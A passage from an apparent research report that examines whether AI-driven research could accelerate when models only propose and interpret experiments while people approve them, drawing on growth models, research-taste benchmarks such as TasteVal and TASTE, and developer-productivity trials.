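AI progress can keep accelerating while people still do some of the research, if their share of the work keeps shrinking. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over all research tasks, but progress can still explode if AI becomes efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does, which increases the supply of AI labour. The share of tasks that only people can do must also fall fast enough. If it doesn't, those tasks take up more and more of the total effort and limit the rate of progress, which economists call the Baumol effect.

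Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, similar to *r*, that has to exceed 1. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the shrinking human share. In simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the spread of outcomes than all the other inputs together.

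The 3.45 figure is based on evidence about agents. Tadepalli uses AI's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete without help, to infer how quickly the human share falls. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. A company that withheld autonomy from its AI would give up most of this automation. Its human share would stop falling once it reached the time people need to read and approve proposals. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is then impossible, however efficient the AI becomes.

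The model is more generous than Amdahl's law about how high progress can go before people hold it back. Its ceiling on research capacity is:

ceiling = staff × (1 / human share)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) describes how well extra output on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. At σ = 0 extra output doesn't help at all, and the formula gives a ceiling of 10 for a human share of 10%. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the ceiling is over 350. That value might be reasonable for tasks such as coding and data analysis, where more of one can reduce the need for the other. It is harder to defend when the human task is approval, because extra code can't replace a missing decision, although an unusually well-argued proposal could make several later decisions unnecessary.

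The company could also keep progress from slowing by hiring more researchers or buying more chips, as companies have done throughout the recent boom, but people and factories multiply much more slowly than software. Or each new model could give better advice than the last about which experiments to run, so that the same staff and chips produce more. People could keep doing the same share of the work, so this route is the most open to a model that only reasons. How far it could go depends partly on how well reasoning can replace experiments.

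### Estimates of substitutability

Critics of the explosion argument have taken values of ρ from other industries. One study of American manufacturing implies a value of about −0.4, which would cap software progress at around 6 times its present pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson says that economists' estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply caps between roughly 2 and 100 times the present pace. He doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can also test ideas on models a thousandth of the size, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

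Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how substitutable compute and labour are from what AI companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labour are substitutes, companies should have responded by spending a larger share of their money on compute. If they are complements, companies should have bought more compute but spent a smaller share on it. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how strongly compute per employee responded to relative prices. This is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ) and is above 1 for substitutes. They estimated it at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

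They then changed one assumption to reflect the possibility that researchers might need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just computing power. These experiments became more expensive over the same period because the largest training runs grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. With this change, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A true value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

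The same purchases support opposite conclusions, depending on what we assume researchers need, and the data can't settle which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments each company can run therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated computing prices differently.

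Davidson answers the compute objection without relying on any of these estimates. He argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and when software becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Software progress therefore increases both inputs. This argument fails if experiments must keep pace with the largest models, but he points out that training runs have grown so much faster than the world's supply of computing power that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over ten years, and algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. He still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold gain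 in effective training compute within a year.

### Innovations that need scale

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives a reason to think large experiments matter. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted past improvements into those that help models of any size and those that help only large models. Multi-query attention, a method that saves memory, is an example of the second kind. It seemed to offer little in 2019, when researchers tested it on small models that had memory to spare, but became valuable as models grew.

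The group also tested some improvements on a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Three of them, which work at any model size, together cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 3.5. By contrast, Josephson puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, at 10 to 50 times in large models. He estimates that improvements of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He bases this estimate mostly on the literature, since his group had only a small model to experiment on, and it excludes the methods that developers apply after initial training.

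An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much training. Extending the trend to the much larger models of recent years gives a factor of more than 20,000, mostly from just two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. The exact figure is unreliable because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

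If the pattern is right, though, studies have credited researchers with gains that came partly from making models bigger, and estimates of *r* are too high. The essay's author also thinks that earlier studies underestimated the speed of software progress, which would make *r* too low. On balance, he now considers an explosion less likely, and gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a year. He also notes that much recent progress may have come from better training data, which may depend less on scale.

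A model that only gives advice might propose an architecture as important as the transformer, but researchers could miss its value if they tested it only on small models. However, the comparison between the transformer and the LSTM used very small models, and the transformer's growing advantage was already visible in them. Someone who looked at how the gain changed with model size could have guessed what would happen at larger scales. A good adviser might be especially useful for designing such tests and interpreting the results.

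### More researchers, or faster ones

Two teams that make the same discovery add no more to knowledge than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models neglect this problem. These models usually include diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, but a large enough workforce can still make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process.

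He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide and combine their work. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research.

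Trammell's argument mainly concerns huge numbers of AI researchers, and a non-autonomous model adds to the quality of research more than to the number of people doing it. But his point that copies of the same AI model share the same biases applies directly to models that only advise. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A thousand researchers who all consult the same model may also end up testing the same ideas.

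*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue that more and better labour would make a large difference even without extra compute. The thought experiment starts with an AI company that is worse off than today's.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 times NormalCorp's |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
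| Quality | All at today's median | Today's normal mix | All world-class |
| Total experiment compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

SlowCorp has enough chips to use as much computing power in its week as NormalCorp uses in a year, but it seems obvious that SlowCorp would achieve far less. The essay guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, so it should bring a similar gain, and the essay's best guess is a factor of 20. Anyone who expects little from automation has to explain why labour matters so much below today's level but so little above it. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same argument about a company like ours and would be right to expect a large gain.

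One commenter replied that companies have adapted to their current mix of labour and compute. SlowCorp would do badly partly because a large training run takes longer than a week, but a company that had always lived with that limit would have found ways to train faster. SlowCorp's failure may therefore make labour look more valuable than it is. But AutomatedCorp could also benefit from adapting, by finding new methods that suit its abundant labour.

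Much of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed, which a company loses if a person must approve each step. The part of the argument about quality still applies. If replacing good researchers with median ones would badly damage a laboratory, giving median researchers excellent advice should help it a lot.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have since built a model that treats this kind of quality separately. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides research into carrying out experiments and having the taste to choose and interpret them well. Roughly:

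research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and compute, which are mild complements. Once AI has automated coding, further coding improvements help less and less because the company runs short of compute. Better research taste doesn't have this limit, because it multiplies the value of every experiment. The growth model sets the taste of a median researcher at 1 and that of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7, and it lets AI's taste rise beyond the human range.

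If a model that only gave advice had the taste of the best researchers, and everybody in the company followed its advice, the company's average taste would rise about 3.4-fold on these figures. If labour uplift had also reached 10 and ρ were −0.2, software progress would be about 9 times as fast and overall progress nearly 5 times as fast, compared with 2.8 and 1.8 without the improvement in taste. The gain could be larger, because Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one, and the median answer was 6 times.

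The gain would still be a single jump if the adviser's taste then stayed the same. The AI Futures Model also allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the last purely because taste keeps improving. This happens if taste rises faster than ideas become harder to find. It happened in 38% of simulations using the settings that Lifland considers most plausible. A fixed human share of the work does not rule it out, because throughput can stay constant. This is the clearest way a model that only reasons could produce accelerating progress, but researchers would have to act on recommendations that they were less and less able to judge.

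AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the rest are guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, trusts the model's dates more than its estimates of how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Its median forecast for fully automated coding is three to five years later than that of the group's earlier model, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

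One reader of the growth model also questioned whether taste can grow independently of throughput. On this view, taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and it loses value as the field moves to problems where those rules no longer apply. An AI model could improve its taste a great deal at once by absorbing every textbook and every expert's recollections, but to keep improving it would need new results, which would arrive only as fast as people and chips could produce them.

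## Experiments in which the model only proposes and interprets

A model with good enough research taste could speed up research a great deal through advice alone, but forecasts such as the AI Futures Model have largely had to rely on guesses about how good AI models' taste is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it directly. In the experiment, one AI model decides what to try and interprets the results, while another does all the coding. This resembles a laboratory where people carry out a model's suggestions, but with an AI agent in place of the people.

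### How TasteVal works

The model under test, called the Researcher, receives a research problem and some data, then describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) and reports the results. The Researcher reads the report and describes the next experiment. It can search the web, read files and take notes, but it can't run experiments itself or see the Coder's code. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score should come from the choice and interpretation of experiments, not from programming skill.

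Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no solutions end up in training data, but they published a similar task that they did not use. The Researcher must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and much of it is spam, cookie notices and navigation menus. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection. The score is that model's average error in predicting good-quality text, with every language counting equally. In a sample exchange, the Researcher first proposes an equal share of each language with no filtering, as a baseline for judging later selections. This means repeating the Zulu text more than four times.

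Two more AI models enforce the division of labour. One rejects experiment descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

An attempt ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or when 120 hours have passed, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, normally with six attempts per task. They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. The experts were first paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn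 compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

### Measuring taste in chip-hours

The TasteVal compute multiplier is how much less experiment compute a model needs than an expert to reach the same score:

multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs / chip-hours the model needs

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. In their example, the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passes after 20, so the model's multiplier is 2. This comparison works badly for models far below the expert's level, so they measure older models against GPT-4 and the newest ones against Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the expert's scale.

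A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean a company could manage with half as many chips, because a longer run lets the Researcher learn from more rounds of results, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments in each round.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each final result was, regardless of how much chip time it took. They used a scale on which a simple starting solution scores 0 and the expert's solution scores 1.

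| Model | TasteVal compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's result. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

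The final results show no such acceleration, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both findings can hold if scores rise quickly at first and then level off, because a slightly better researcher then reaches a given score much sooner without finishing far ahead. Opus 5.5 matched the expert in less than half the chip time, but its final improvement over the starting solution was only 14% larger than the expert's. So the acceleration is in how soon models find solutions of expert quality, while the amount by which they exceed that quality has grown more steadily.

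### One model or two

A model that can't see the code or the machine might do worse research. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job, including writing and running the experiments. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the separate Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the split arrangement could be anywhere from about 30% worse to 70% better.

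The single agent, however, carried out about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often, and cost $101 per attempt instead of $190. It was also slightly more likely to pursue apparent improvements that were only noise.

The comparison suggests that written proposals and reports can convey most of what a good AI researcher contributes. It does not show that research can do without agents, because both arrangements include one. The Coder can execute any command, and the Researcher is also an agent in the sense used here, since it works through a series of experiments without a person approving any of them. TasteVal therefore measures how good a model's research decisions are when something else carries them out, not how fast people could act on them.

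### Replacing the Coder with a human engineer

The multiplier counts only chip time, so it would stay the same if a human engineer ran the same experiments equally well, though the work would take longer. Across all models, the median attempt lasted 48 hours. Experiments took up to 40 of those hours, so thinking and coding added only about eight.

Opus 5.5 had about 23 experiments accepted in a typical 40-hour attempt. At a steady rate, it would match the expert's final score after about 17 chip-hours and ten experiments, which takes roughly a day with the Coder. If a human engineer instead needed half a working day to write and check the code for each experiment, those ten experiments would take a working week. The best human attempts used about 43 experiments each, which would take the same engineer more than four weeks. Replacing the Coder with this engineer would therefore make the model-led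 project about five times slower, but still about four times faster than the expert-led one.

That fourfold lead is probably an overestimate. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Fable 5.1 combines several training runs into one experiment, while people usually change one thing at a time. If Opus 5.5 does the same and its experiments take the engineer twice as long to code, the lead falls to about twofold.

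The engineer could also get the code from a non-autonomous model. If this cut the engineer's time per experiment from half a day to half an hour, ten experiments would take five hours of work. Results that came in at night would still have to wait until morning, but that delay matters less when each experiment runs for days.

A person might improve the research as well. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and they ignored any later gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. An engineer could insist on repeats. But people might also reject good proposals they didn't understand. TasteVal doesn't show which effect is larger, because none of its experts worked with a model's advice, as a company's engineers would if the company didn't let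 the model act on its own.

### Quick feedback and familiar ideas

TasteVal's tasks are unusually convenient. Each fits on one chip, and scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes. By contrast, researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress, which may be a poor one.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The lower figures also understate how the models would compare with experts working under the same conditions, because the experts could see their scores. Both models tried to build their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training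 data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, so this small experiment gives no sign that progress is slower on messier problems.

The solutions were also fairly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the solutions that models had submitted into four classes:

- **Tuned:** a known recipe with adjusted settings.
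- **Composed:** a new combination of published methods.
- **Modified:** a combination in which at least one method has changed structurally.
- **Invented:** a solution with at least one component that is new to the literature.

More successful attempts tended to combine or modify methods instead of just tuning them, but none of the 540 solutions was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything either, as 20% of their submissions were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Many of the models were less original than the experts. Most submissions from attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 were only Tuned, and no model before GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one Modified submission in 30. The lack of inventions may just mean that 40 chip-hours are too few for anyone to develop a new method. But skill at combining known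 methods is weak evidence that models could supply the fundamental ideas that Drexler expected people to keep providing.

### Predicting results instead of running experiments

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Predicting results is a good use for a non-autonomous model because it requires no action.

Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from four tasks and asked models to predict their scores. The models saw the description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn then divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. The errors of today's best models are about halfway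 between the two.

The average error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This improvement is much slower than the recent growth of the compute multiplier, so better numerical prediction probably explains only part of that growth.

People are not very good at such predictions either. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked human experts and language models which idea had performed better in tests. On pairs about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on thousands of earlier pairs and could search for papers scored 64.4% on the same subject and 77% across all subjects. Ordinary models of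 the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. With a predictor that was right 77% of the time, a team that could test only one idea from each pair would choose the better one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% at random.

More thinking may also reduce the number of experiments a model needs. In TasteVal, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that kept thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement, and it cost 53% more. It often wrote numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. A non-autonomous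 model could do all of this in a written answer.

### Choosing what to work on

Every TasteVal task starts with a problem somebody else has chosen, so TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems themselves. In a real laboratory, choosing badly can waste months of good experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this skill. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree on 77%.

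Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the test, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

Baig and colleagues needed this filtering because researchers agreed so little at first. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. Among strongly confident preferences after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Requiring a two-point difference in scores raised it to an estimated 77%, but that estimate comes partly from pairs in which different people scored the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

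A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post objected that the researchers had discussed their answers while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter thought both sides had made too little effort, and estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web.

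The models also made some avoidable mistakes. Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues improved the models' accuracy on 18 such pairs by 17 points just by removing the question. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy.

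Strong general ability is not enough to do well on the test. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. With 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. But the results don't show the rapid improvement seen in TasteVal.

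Two other attempts to measure how well models choose problems also had discouraging results. In December 2025, Parv Mahajan and two co-authors tested in *TastyBench* whether models could predict how quickly papers would gain citations. They report that models near the frontier were "quite bad" at it, though they suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good taste. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This matches the contrast between TasteVal and TASTE, although political science may be a poor guide to AI research.

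### Preferences and outcomes

Opus 5.0 did slightly better than the best experts on TasteVal, but about as well as a coin toss on TASTE. One reason is that in TasteVal, the Researcher proposes an idea, sees the result and tries again, usually more than 20 times. In TASTE, a model makes a single judgement and is never shown how the research would have turned out. A model with mediocre first guesses could still be a useful adviser when feedback is quick, but much less useful when each attempt takes months.

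The other reason is that the two tests define the right answer differently. TasteVal ranks solutions by their scores when run, whereas TASTE ranks proposals by a confident researcher's preference, without anyone carrying them out. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could show that the researcher preferred the worse proposal, and a model that had chosen the better one would have lost a point for a correct choice.

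Another 21% of disagreements came from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality. Experiments can't fully settle these disagreements, because people may want different things from research. A low score on TASTE may mean that a model predicts results badly, applies different priorities or misreads what the researchers wanted. Only poor prediction is direct evidence that the model's proposals would fail.

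Earlier studies show that first impressions of a research idea can differ greatly from its results. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers scored these and a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. At the time, this was striking evidence that models could help with the first step of research, proposing ideas.

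*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested what happened when people carried out such ideas. Forty-three experts each received a randomly assigned idea, from either a person or a model, and spent more than 100 hours turning it into a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

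This second study is close to the arrangement this report considers, because a model supplied the idea and people did the rest. However, it used models much weaker than today's, and each person worked from a fixed idea instead of returning to the model for advice after every result. TasteVal suggests that newer models are much better at giving such repeated advice. Still, the second study shows that a company could waste a lot of human time by choosing among AI-generated ideas based on how good they look.

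### From test results to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated what their trend would mean for the AI Futures Model if that trend held for AI research in general. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since December 2025, the TasteVal compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on that index. Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the model imply a doubling about every 8 points.

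| Forecast | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation extends less than a year of rapid growth well into the future, and it assumes that the growth rate on one chip also applies to research at the largest AI companies. It also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, including the choice of problems, improve equally fast. The results of TASTE and of Hall and Myers cast doubt on this. Progress could also be faster than the calculation suggests. Companies may not yet be training models specifically for research taste. An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert,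 so there is room to spend more on each attempt, which might improve the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn's second calculation, which is more directly relevant to keeping people involved, uses a mathematical model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In that model, AI progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the capabilities index increases research effort by roughly 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%, excluding improvements in research taste.

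If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to human researchers, adding the TasteVal trend would make progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this holds only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. People's share of a company's research spending isn't the same as their share of the work, since a few highly paid researchers might direct many experiments. Still, the calculation suggests that even very rapid gains in research taste may not make progress self-sustaining while people remain a large part of the research budget.

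## Trials of people with AI help, and tests of agents working alone

TasteVal's human experts worked without AI advice, so their scores don't show how much faster people work with it. Randomised trials can measure this. Experimenters randomly choose who can use an AI tool, so any consistent difference in speed between people with and without it should come from the tool. The best-known trials tested ordinary programming, which is only one step of AI research, and the earliest used tools that newer models surpassed long ago.

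### Code completion

A code-completion assistant predicts what a programmer will write next and shows it in grey. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. The assistant does not run any code, which makes it the simplest kind of non-autonomous help.

In mid-2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them Copilot, GitHub's code-completion tool. Everyone had to write a simple web server that passed twelve tests, and faster work was paid more. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a saving of 55.8%. That is a labour uplift of about 2.3, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 9.

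A small program written from scratch suits such a tool well. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a harder task. Starting from ten files of unfamiliar code, the engineers had to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product. They had to search, read and fix tests as well as write code. The AI group had code completion, a tool that adjusted pasted code to fit the code around it, and another that wrote code from a short instruction. This group took about 21% less time than the other engineers, an uplift of 1.3, again with a wide interval.

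Neither trial shows what happens in people's normal jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

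These experiments were untidy because the companies ran them for business reasons. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised the figure to 42.5%. Microsoft then ended the experiment early because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too.

The Google and company results both show an uplift of about 1.3 for coding. In the hypothetical project described earlier, where each ten-day round of research includes two days of coding, that would save less than half a day per round and make the project 4% faster. However, today's models can write the whole program, whereas completion tools could suggest only a few lines at a time.

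### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The next well-known trial had a very different result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and two colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied 16 programmers who maintain large public software projects. The programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each.

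Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it where it didn't help. They already knew their code very well. The projects were big and complicated, averaging over a million lines. The AI didn't know the unwritten rules that the developers had absorbed over the years. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Checking and correcting can therefore take more time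 than the model saves, in which case its advice has to improve before it can speed up the work.

The slowdown is consistent with the earlier trials. Peng's freelancers were starting a new program, and the Google engineers were reading code they had never seen. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains in both situations. AI researchers do some work like that in the earlier trials and some like that in Becker's, since they write many short programs for new experiments but also maintain big shared systems for training models.

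The gap between belief and measurement is a reason for caution about any estimate based on asking staff how much AI helps them. The error doesn't always go the same way. Participants in the trial by Peng and colleagues guessed that Copilot gave a 35% gain, less than the measured gain.

This trial also can't isolate the effect of autonomy, because its measured effect combines the use of chat assistants and agents. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool, and most used Cursor, a code editor that offers both a chat assistant and an agent that edits files and runs commands.

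### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
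| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates moved towards a speed-up, although both newer intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing. Some people refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he was assigned by coin flip to do without AI.

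An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. Doing everything takes 38 hours without AI and about 18 with it, an uplift of 2.1. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will measure an uplift of only 1.1. But 2.1 may be too high as a measure of value, because without AI the developer might have decided that the long task wasn't worth doing.

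METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers also started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so nobody could say how long either task had taken. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% by making deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

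### Agents on well-defined research tasks

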